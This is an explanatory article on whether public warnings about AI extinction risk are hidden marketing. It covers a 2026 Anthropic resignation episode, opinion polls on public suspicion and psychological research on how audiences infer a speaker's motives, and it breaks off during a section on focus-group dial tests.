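# Are AI risk warnings covert promotion? Advocacy, industry marketing and fear-based messages

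## What is suspected, and of whom

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm. The harms range from job losses and cyberattacks to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Company heads, researchers, campaigners and politicians all make such warnings. Many people who hear them suspect that the speaker is promoting something and has kept quiet about wanting to sell a product, win favourable rules or please a funder. A hidden motive is an unstated aim like these that would change how the audience reads the message.

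The suspicion predates the events that made it well known. In November 2025 CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that some in Silicon Valley accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of exaggerating the risks to boost his business. Amodei replied that his concerns were genuine, that people could already check some of his claims, and that the rest would depend on the future.

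### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither of these frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced much of the thread, in which Coxon anticipated the suspicion of promotion by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives, if anything, toned down their fears for the press.

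Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that the 10% estimate was Hubinger's own and not a company forecast.

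But Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, which had announced on 1 June that it had submitted draft papers for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of stock to the public (Anthropic, 2026). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely took his post for either a communications gaffe or "a calculated dose of fear marketing". ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, a trade article for communications staff, treated it as a gaffe, arguing that the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon had done the company more damage than Coxon had. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) was closer to the marketing view, arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world how important their work is and how much investment it deserves. If he is right, such warnings are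 a form of what the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's inflated claims.

Hubinger had said nothing very new, which counts somewhat against the idea of a stunt timed for the share sale. Axios noted that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei had said a year earlier that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Somebody at Anthropic may still have welcomed the timing, though nobody has produced evidence of it.

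David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, raised a different suspicion, that of coordination. *The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article, repeated Sacks's timeline and added that staff of advocacy groups shared the thread within 15 minutes. Some of those groups receive grants from a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The newsletter's author concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. The timeline does show that someone briefed a newspaper in advance, as people often do before an announcement. Such planning doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

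Officials were also divided. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, promised a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones wrote to the UN secretary-general and others that opinions ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" ahead of the companies going public. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes his conclusion: "Either way, governments must now step in".

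Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and said Coxon had been criticising the industry as a whole and not Anthropic, as Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reported. Coxon disavowed that account almost at once, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spent some time at a protest outside the company's headquarters, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reported.

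### Four questions that people merge

Much of the argument about Coxon and Hubinger repeated itself because people answered one question and thought they had answered another. There are at least four questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether the speaker conceals that gain.

Whether a warning about AI is true depends on what future AI systems will do and whether anyone can control them, not on how many people see it. Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to public anger over data centres and partly to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim,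 whether true or false, comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it.

Some evidence suggests that people in the AI industry who warn about its risks believe what they say. Coxon and Hubinger testified that their colleagues are sincere, and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to the record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence, years before Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Even some harsh critics accept that the warnings are sincere. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else and now seems to believe it.

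It is hard to establish whether those who issue a warning gain from it, because they can gain without intending to. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". Gain is also hard to measure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day it said it would delay work on its next model to meet safety goals, but the investor article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other causes for the rise, among them rumours of strong November revenue and the stock's entry into global share indexes.

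As for concealment, the share sale was public knowledge three months before Coxon resigned. Anthropic later warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counted nearly a third of the 335 pages as risk disclosure. American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and investors can sue if a company omits one, so the passage is weak evidence of candour. Still, it makes it difficult to say that Anthropic hid either the warning or its financial interest. A sceptic who calls the warnings "covert" promotion must therefore mean that Anthropic hid its intention, which an outsider cannot determine from a prospectus.

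The answers can combine in almost any way. A smoke alarm manufacturer profits from telling people that house fires kill, and the warning is true. William Miller, the American preacher who expected Christ to return by 1844, seems to have been entirely sincere, but he was wrong. A gas company that secretly paid for a campaign about how coal smoke damages lungs would be hiding its gain, but the warning would still be true.

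### What a motive can and cannot show

The genetic fallacy is rejecting or accepting a claim solely because of where it came from. Even if Hubinger had posted only to raise Anthropic's valuation, his motive would not change the probability of extinction. The argument "he profits from saying it, so it is false" needs a premise that nobody believes, that people who profit from a claim only ever make false ones.

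It is also a fallacy to think a forecast is better because the forecaster has no financial motive. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. That answers an accusation about his motives but does not make his forecast any better. People who play down the risk can also have a financial interest. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is not worried about extinction, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

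Still, a speaker's motive matters when the audience has to take their word, because the evidence then rests mostly on the speaker's reliability. If the speaker lays out an argument or publishes test results, others can check them, and the speaker's income doesn't matter. Much of Coxon's thread was testimony about what insiders believe and what competition might push them to do. Sacks fairly observed that Coxon revealed no hidden document or incident.

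In probability theory, a warning's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. If a listener thinks a danger is 10% likely, and the speaker would warn 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25%. If the speaker had so much to gain from warning that they would do it 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. A strong motive can therefore make a warning useless as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. The estimate should fall below 10% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger, which would be an odd assumption even about someone with a commercial motive.

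One check is to ask people without the motive. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These researchers could all be making the same mistake, but few of them had company stock to sell.

### Who gives the warnings, and where their money comes from

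Frontier developers earn revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models, and they rely on investors' capital while they grow. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) valued the seven founders' combined stake at roughly $150 billion at the offer price. Developers are therefore vendors, meaning anyone who earns money from a product or service that the warning makes more attractive. A warning can also hurt their business. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident could bring public backlash and stricter regulation.

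Employees of AI companies receive salaries and, usually, shares that "vest", or become theirs, only after a set period. Coxon said the period at Anthropic is six months, and he left after four. Leaving a company does not always end the financial interest, and he still holds equity in OpenAI. Because a former employee may have no stake in one company but still have one in another, it is useful to ask what the person still owns.

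Security firms, auditors, consultants and insurers charge for reducing or covering the harms that AI may cause, and they can sell more when their customers fear those harms more. Fear leads to sales more directly for them than for AI developers, whose customers must buy the product that frightens them.

Advocacy groups are organisations that work mainly to change policy or opinion and sell no related product. They depend on donations and grants, which pay their staff, so alarm can help them too by bringing in donors. Their leaders may also earn royalties or speaking fees.

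Many of these groups are funded by philanthropists, whose wealth sometimes comes from AI itself. Amuse on X reports that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with him, recommended $516,000 in 2025 for the advocacy group Encode AI. The fund lists such recommendations openly, so this is a conflict of interest rather than a case of a front group, an organisation that hides who funds or directs it. These financial ties may grow, because Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, about $120 billion at the offer price. The budget of any safety group that accepts some of that money will rise and fall with Anthropic's stock.

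Political committees collect donations and spend them on elections. Their donors may include AI companies, people who fear AI companies, or a particular company's rivals, and their staff and consultants are paid whichever side the donors are on. Academics draw university salaries and compete for research grants from governments, foundations and sometimes companies. Some also consult, found start-ups or move between universities and AI labs. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

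### Marketing, lobbying and advocacy

Accusations about these speakers often use "marketing", "lobbying" and "advocacy" as if they were synonyms. Marketing is communication meant to make people buy a product, invest in a company or think well of it. Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials over a law, a rule or a government decision. Advocacy is public argument for a cause or policy, whoever the audience is. Lobbying for a cause is therefore a form of advocacy, but a company that asks an official for a contract is lobbying with little or no advocacy. American tax law relies on a similar distinction. A charity may argue for a cause as much as it likes, may lobby only within limits, and may not back candidates.

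One act can be advocacy, marketing and lobbying at once. In September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-part plan for slowing AI development. The essay was advocacy because it made a public case for a policy. Asked about these dangers on CNN, he also described Anthropic as the most responsible company, a claim that is useful for marketing. In October, a draft AI bill of Anthropic's leaked, and drafting a bill for legislators is lobbying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, and not clearly better than no law, given how many state laws it would have overridden.

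David Karpf (2026) concluded from the overlap, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei should not set the pace of the race, even if his concern is genuine, because he heads the company that is winning it. The objection is to Amodei's role, so it would apply even if he were right about every danger.

Campaigns can also attract supporters with different motives. Shortly before Anthropic's share sale, the largest in history, Nobel and Turing laureates signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which called the company unsafe. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists among the other signatories Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, itself an AI company, and Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants faster AI development. These signatories are very unlikely to have had the same reasons for signing, but they all put their names to an attack on the sale in the week it took place. That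 is hard to reconcile with the view that safety campaigners work to promote Anthropic.

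## How common the suspicion is

In September 2026, about one in four American adults thought that AI leaders were warning of human extinction as a marketing stunt. The figure comes from what appears to be the only published poll that asked directly about the motive. Most other polls that people cite on this subject instead measure distrust of AI companies, or the belief that others exaggerate AI's importance or its dangers.

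Someone can hold any one of these opinions without the others. A person who thinks Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is reckless may distrust him and therefore take his warnings seriously. Another may think that films have led people to exaggerate the risk of extinction, but never doubt that those people are sincere. Neither suspects a hidden motive, unlike someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that companies mention the danger mainly to attract investors.

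### The one poll about motives

The London research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% said they thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Coxon had resigned the week before the poll, and Amodei had published his call for a slowdown the day before it began.

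Landymore calls these sceptics "a loud minority" and concludes that the public mostly believes what AI leaders say. The 26% figure alone cannot support that conclusion, because he gives neither the wording of the question nor the answers of the other 74%, some of whom may have had no opinion. If a third of the sample was unsure, for example, the people who thought the warnings sincere would outnumber the sceptics by much less than his article implies.

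"Marketing stunt" is also a strong phrase. A respondent who thought that Altman wanted rules that would shut out smaller rivals, or that fear helped sales without anybody planning it, might well have rejected it, so 26% may understate the wider suspicion. On the other hand, asking about a stunt introduces the idea to people who had never considered it, and some of them will agree because it sounds shrewd. Coxon had already publicized the phrase a few days earlier by denying that his thread was a marketing stunt. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

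The same poll gives some reason to think that people judge the motive behind the warnings separately from the danger. Only 22% of respondents rated the chance that AI would destroy humanity as very small or nil. If Public First put both questions to everyone, at least 4% of respondents suspected a stunt but did not dismiss the danger. The real figure is probably higher, since it is unlikely that everyone who dismissed the danger also suspected a stunt.

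No pollster seems to have asked why campaigners, academics or politicians warn about AI. The 26% figure is about industry leaders, so it doesn't measure suspicion of advocacy groups that sell nothing. There is no earlier poll to compare it with, so it can't show whether the suspicion has been growing.

### Distrust of AI companies

Far more people distrust AI companies than suspect that the warnings are a publicity stunt. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, with 29% answering "not so much" and 45% none at all. Only 3% trusted the leaders a lot, and 21% had some trust. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a Turkish news report.

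Even if everyone who suspected a stunt also distrusted the leaders, they would make up only about a third of those who distrusted them. The comparison is rough because the two polls used different samples and questions, but a 48-point gap is too wide for sampling to explain.

Many other people who distrust AI companies seem to think the companies are careless. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People who believed the companies had invented the danger would have little reason to complain that they were doing too little about it. "Serious harm" could mean job losses or cyberattacks to some respondents and extinction to others. But 69% said they had followed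 the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so most respondents had heard at least something of the warnings.

Other measures of distrust are less relevant. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey made with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But the question covered any business that uses AI, so respondents may have been thinking of banks or employers. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March 2026, 76% said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, as The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported. That question didn't cover companies' reasons for talking about AI's dangers.

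Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Suspicion of the companies' warnings is only one of many possible reasons for disliking them.

CBS News and YouGov came closer to the question of motives by asking Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI. They surveyed 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. CBS News (2026) reported that large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine and to make people's tasks simpler. Since each motive drew a majority, some respondents, and probably many, must have attributed both selfish and generous aims to the companies.

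The Politico figure comes from a question about a "stunt", which leaves little room for mixed motives. CBS News and YouGov did ask about motives, but for promoting AI, which is nearly the opposite of warning people about it. Someone who thinks OpenAI wants power may see its warnings as part of its effort to gain it, or may equally see them as a rare moment of honesty that goes against the company's commercial interests.

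### Whether people think AI is exaggerated

The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. It found that 36% thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really is, 36% thought the descriptions were about right, and 21% thought people were making it a bigger deal than it is. Pew recruits its panel through random samples of home addresses, which makes its results more representative than those of most online polls. People cite these figures as evidence on whether the public thinks AI is overhyped. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, for example, published them under a heading saying that the public does not think this.

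Pew Research Center asked about AI's importance. Respondents who chose "bigger deal" may have been tired of promises about productivity or of hearing about killer robots, and those who chose "smaller deal" could have been thinking of cancer cures or lost jobs. The pollsters did not ask whether anyone exaggerates on purpose or what they would gain from it.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin in September 2025 that she had wanted the question partly because she felt "a little saturated" by the daily headlines about AI. She took the low figure to mean that people accept "there is something real to this". That seems a fair reading of what people thought of the technology, but the figure is weaker evidence of what they thought of the people who talk about it.

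The Pew result bears on the charge of criti-hype, because anyone who makes that charge must believe that claims about AI are inflated. In mid-2025, only 21% of Americans thought so, at least about AI in general. But a person can suspect a sales pitch without thinking the product is overrated, so the share who suspect hidden motives could be higher.

### The reasons people give unprompted

Pollsters can also ask an open question and see whether anyone mentions a motive. The research organisation Rethink Priorities did this in 2023, asking about a one-sentence statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

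Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed 1,101 American adults recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. It asked whether they agreed with the statement, then asked for a brief explanation. The researchers sorted the explanations from the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could count under several.

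The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more, often climate change. Some said that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) or that it was not a threat yet (21.6%). Fewer thought that humans would keep AI under control (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%) or thought it incapable of harm (5%). Only 2.9%, about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction.

The researchers list no theme for commercial motives. They did create one for the objection that AI has no physical body, which only two people raised, so the idea that the warning was a sales pitch is unlikely to have come up often. Even the respondents who mentioned science fiction were not accusing anyone of dishonesty. One of them wrote that "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which implies that the speakers believe what they say.

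Suspicion may have been more common in 2023 than these answers show. The researchers asked people to explain their response to a sentence, and someone who thought nuclear war was more urgent could do that without mentioning who had signed it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but many respondents may not have known this. The researchers also coded only what people stated outright. One respondent called the risk of extinction "overblown" but did not say whether he thought anyone was exaggerating it for money.

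The researchers did not code the answers of people who agreed with the statement, some of whom may also have been suspicious. They also caution that people often don't know why they hold an opinion and produce a reason afterwards. They did not weight the sample to match the American population. Those who disagreed were under 34 on average, and the younger half were much more likely than the older half to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), so an older sample might have given a different mix of reasons.

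Later interviews suggest that responses depend heavily on the prompt. From 15 to 30 April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 American adults to imagine speaking directly to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. This time 32% talked about corporate responsibility and trust, a theme that includes profit motives. Three years of news about the industry may explain part of the difference from 2023, but people asked to address company leaders will naturally think about what those leaders want.

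The 32% does not measure the suspicion either. YouGov's theme also covers transparency and the duty to explain what AI can do, and the interviewees were volunteers willing to chat with a machine, so they do not represent the country. One woman wanted the companies kept out of rule-making because she did not trust them to make decisions "not influenced by profits", but she was talking about what they build, and it is unknown whether she would have said the same about their warnings.

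### Why commentators sound more suspicious than the public

Opinion columns alone could give the impression that most people regard the warnings as promotion. Seymour and Serazio were not the only ones to call them a sales pitch. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), published six months before Coxon resigned, former technology executive Steve Dowling described the warnings of AI company heads as "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence", along with audience engagement and a little ego. According to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, some commentators in September did not believe Coxon's denial that his thread was marketing. President Trump went further and called the fears about AI a hoax.

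Part of the difference is probably that commentators have to add something to the news. A reporter can write that a researcher is frightened, but a columnist also needs an interpretation, and an obvious one is that the researcher has a hidden motive. A few dozen writers can produce most of what a reader sees on the subject, and when readers share these articles, the view looks more common than it is.

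Commentators also know more about the money. Axios presented Amodei's case for the careful development of powerful AI alongside the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026, at a $380 billion valuation. People who don't follow funding rounds have less reason to make that connection. If this explains the gap, more of the public may become suspicious as they learn about the companies' finances, and a poll taken after Anthropic's share sale might give a higher figure than Politico's.

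Expectations about AI may also affect who suspects a hidden motive. Pew found that 76% of AI experts expected the technology to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public. A warning from an AI company is puzzling to people who expect AI to do mostly good, and a hidden motive would explain it. People who already expect harm need no such explanation, because the warning only confirms what they thought. This is a guess, since commentators are not the same people as Pew's experts, but Wiblin said that he and other insiders were "completely out of touch" with how the public feels about AI.

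Finally, survey respondents usually can't give the kind of mixed judgement a commentator can. Dowling named four motives in one sentence. In the same article, Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives argue the warnings reflect genuine concern. A reader could accept both accounts and still not know how to answer a question about a "marketing stunt".

Even a president's opinion may have limited influence. Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, but in a Politico poll, 60% of his 2024 voters said there was at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity.

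## Why audiences look for a hidden motive

People rarely know for certain why a stranger is warning them. When Sam Altman says that AI is dangerous, listeners can't tell whether he is afraid, wants a particular law or hopes to impress investors, so they have to guess from what they know about him and people in his position. Psychologists have studied this kind of guessing for decades, mostly with experiments on advertising, local politics and campus disputes. Their findings may not fully apply to AI, but they help explain why the same warning can make one person trust a company more and another trust it less.

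### How people infer a motive

Over years of dealing with advertisements, salespeople and political campaigns, people form beliefs about how and why others try to persuade them. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) calls these beliefs persuasion knowledge and describes how people use them to cope with persuasion attempts.

According to the model, a message changes meaning once the audience recognises a tactic in it. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp shows no hygiene grade. Some readers will assume this is an oversight, but those who know that businesses like to leave out bad news will suspect that the restaurant is hiding something. Similarly, someone who has learned that technology companies exaggerate may hear "our model could be dangerous" as a boast.

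The psychologists Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people are more likely to infer a hidden motive when one comes easily to mind and they have attention to spare, according to the lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change*. This supports the guess that commentators are more suspicious than the public partly because they follow the funding rounds.

Suspicion can also spread from one speaker to another. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that deceptive advertising makes people sceptical even of unrelated advertisements from other sources. If warnings work the same way, people may distrust a campaigner with nothing to sell because of exaggerations by companies she has never dealt with.

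Warnings may also attract more suspicion than good news does. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* reports an experiment in which negative claims made people more sceptical than positive claims did, and much more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to bad news and therefore think harder about who is telling them and why. But the experiment measured how people felt about a company, and an attack on a company looks more like a rival's tactic than a warning about a technology does.

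Once a listener has thought of a motive, they have to decide how much of the message it explains. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when they see another plausible cause, which he called the discounting principle. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive is afraid of AI and, independently, a 50% chance that he wants publicity. Either motive alone would lead him to issue a warning, and without one he would keep quiet. When he issues a warning, the listener can rule out that he has neither motive, so the chance that he is afraid rises to 67%. If the listener then learns that he did want publicity, the chance falls back to 50%, because he would have issued the warning whether or not he was afraid.

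It doesn't fall below 50%, though, because the two motives are independent in this example and he can have both.

### Biased knowledge and biased reporting

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment in 1978 that separated two reasons for doubting a speaker. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small town in the American West where the main employer was polluting a river. Changing its waste disposal quickly might ruin the company financially, but changing it gradually might ruin the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment.

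Some participants were told that the lawyer had past ties to environmental interests, and others that he had past ties to industry. When he argued for the environment, the first group thought he was sincere but found him less persuasive than the second group did, though both heard the same argument. The first group suspected that his background had distorted his view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias.

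The researchers also varied the lawyer's audience. He spoke either to the company's workers or to environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. When his speech suited his listeners, participants suspected a reporting bias, meaning that he was unwilling to say what he really thought. They considered him insincere, and he persuaded them less.

People who call AI risk warnings a marketing stunt are alleging a reporting bias. Philip Ball, who thinks the industry has come to believe its own extinction story, is closer to alleging a knowledge bias. Coxon's statement that he had given up his unvested Anthropic shares addresses only reporting bias. It would not reassure someone who thinks three years among people worried about superintelligence warped his judgement.

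Wood then tested the effect of knowledge bias with a speaker who disagreed with the audience. She analysed the answers of 288 women studying psychology, who read two interviews with a fictional student called Jim. In the first, Jim was strongly for or strongly against unlimited freedom of speech. In the second, he argued about whether the university should restrict pornography on campus, always taking the side the reader opposed. A control group knew nothing about his views on free speech.

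Some readers saw a Jim whose position on pornography was surprising, because he had defended free speech but now wanted restrictions, or the reverse. They thought factual evidence had influenced him more, and rated him less biased, than readers who saw a predictable Jim did. The surprising Jim also changed readers' opinions somewhat more, but this difference was only marginally significant, and neither version differed reliably from the control group. Readers rated all versions of him about equally sincere.

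Jim's background had a strong effect on why readers thought he had taken his position, a weaker effect on how biased they thought he was, and the weakest effect on their own opinions. If people respond to AI warnings in the same way, many could suspect a motive without changing their view of the danger much. That would fit the Politico poll, in which some people suspected a stunt but did not dismiss the danger.

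How much a motive matters probably also depends on how much the listener cares about the subject. Wood's readers had no strong feelings about the pornography dispute, and they remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position surprised them. She suggests that they took his apparent lack of bias as a good enough reason to believe him. Chaiken (1980) distinguished more generally between people who work through a message's arguments and people who rely on easier cues, such as who is speaking. Someone who thinks AI may take her job therefore has more reason to examine what Amodei says than someone with little interest in AI, who is more likely to decide by what he thinks of Amodei.

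### What suspicion does to a listener

People are often not suspicious enough. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) describes a tendency to draw conclusions about someone's character from behaviour that the situation fully explains. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) review the best-known evidence, experiments in which people read essays by writers who had been told which side to take. Readers still tended to assume that the writers believed what they had written.

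Steven Fein studied how suspicion affects this habit, in experiments with colleagues and in a 1996 paper of his own. People who had a reason to suspect an ulterior motive mostly avoided the mistake. They thought harder about the possible causes of the behaviour and put off judging the person. But they were willing to draw a firm conclusion once they learned something that made the other explanations less plausible.

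Suspicion in Fein's sense is therefore closer to suspended judgement than to disbelief. A suspicious listener who learns what shares a speaker owns, or what he said before he owned any, should be able to make up her mind. A listener who has already decided that every warning is marketing won't change her mind, because she can explain each new fact as part of the campaign.

The effect of distrust can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people the same material from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. People at first gave less weight to the material from untrustworthy sources, but this difference faded over time as they tended to separate the content from its source. Someone who dismisses an executive's warning may remember a few months later only that AI could be very dangerous.

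### Speaking against one's own interest

Kelley also predicted an opposite effect, which he called augmentation. When speakers have a reason to keep quiet but speak anyway, listeners infer that whatever made them speak is strong. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested a version of this idea in 1966. According to Rozenberg Quarterly, a criminal in their study who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive.

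Wood cites it among several experiments in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and persuaded more people than those who took expected ones, though she notes that the effect did not always appear. In her own experiment, Jim persuaded readers no more reliably when his position was surprising than he did in the control group, where readers knew nothing about him. Taking an unexpected position may therefore do little more than remove the disadvantage of taking an expected one.

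A message can similarly become more persuasive by admitting its own weaknesses. The columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, notes that studies since the 1940s have found this effect, especially with educated or sceptical audiences. The evidence is less clear on "stealing thunder", which means revealing damaging information about oneself as part of a persuasive message. Kotowski, in a thesis on the tactic, describes the earlier findings as inconsistent.

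Audiences may look for a hidden motive because they don't always accept that an admission is damaging. For example, few interviewers will admire the candour of a job applicant who names perfectionism as his greatest weakness.

### Why a company's warning can go either way

An AI company that warns about its own product may be arguing against its own interest, like the criminal who wanted stronger law enforcement, or it may be promoting the product. Most people would believe a carmaker that announced its brakes might fail, because it would be hard to see what the carmaker had to gain. But "our model is dangerous" also implies that the model is powerful, and customers and investors want powerful models. The audience has to decide whether the warning hurts the company more than it helps.

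In most experiments on biased sources, the direction of the bias is obvious. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and neutral sources. Anyone can see that the seller's friend is likely to guess high. People disagree about whether an AI company is likely to overstate or understate the dangers of its own technology.

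In April 2026, for example, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it could find serious flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to a few vetted companies. A reader who thinks mainly of the customers Anthropic turned away will see a sacrifice and be more inclined to believe the warning. Olson thought of the coming share sale and detected "the strong whiff of a marketing strategy", though she conceded that the evidence about Mythos was unsettling and hard for outsiders to judge.

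The two readers reason in much the same way but disagree about how the warning affects Anthropic's business. That is a question of fact, and neither can settle it by thinking about Anthropic's character. People who called Evan Hubinger's post a gaffe and people who called it fear marketing disagreed about the same thing.

A warning can also lose credibility because the audience knows that candour is persuasive. Olson mentions the research on admitting weaknesses as a reason to be wary of Altman, who in her view has long understood that such admissions win trust. A listener who thinks this way will give a company no credit for being frank. She may be right to distrust a particular executive, but if she wouldn't have believed anything an honest one could have said, her suspicion isn't evidence of whether he is honest. Some listeners who wouldn't accept words might accept a costly signal, an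 act that would demand too much of a speaker who didn't believe the message.

### The dial tests of July and August 2026

In 2026, Engagious tested warnings about AI on American focus groups and changed its script after finding that company heads failed to convince half of its audience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, showing researchers which lines work.

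The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

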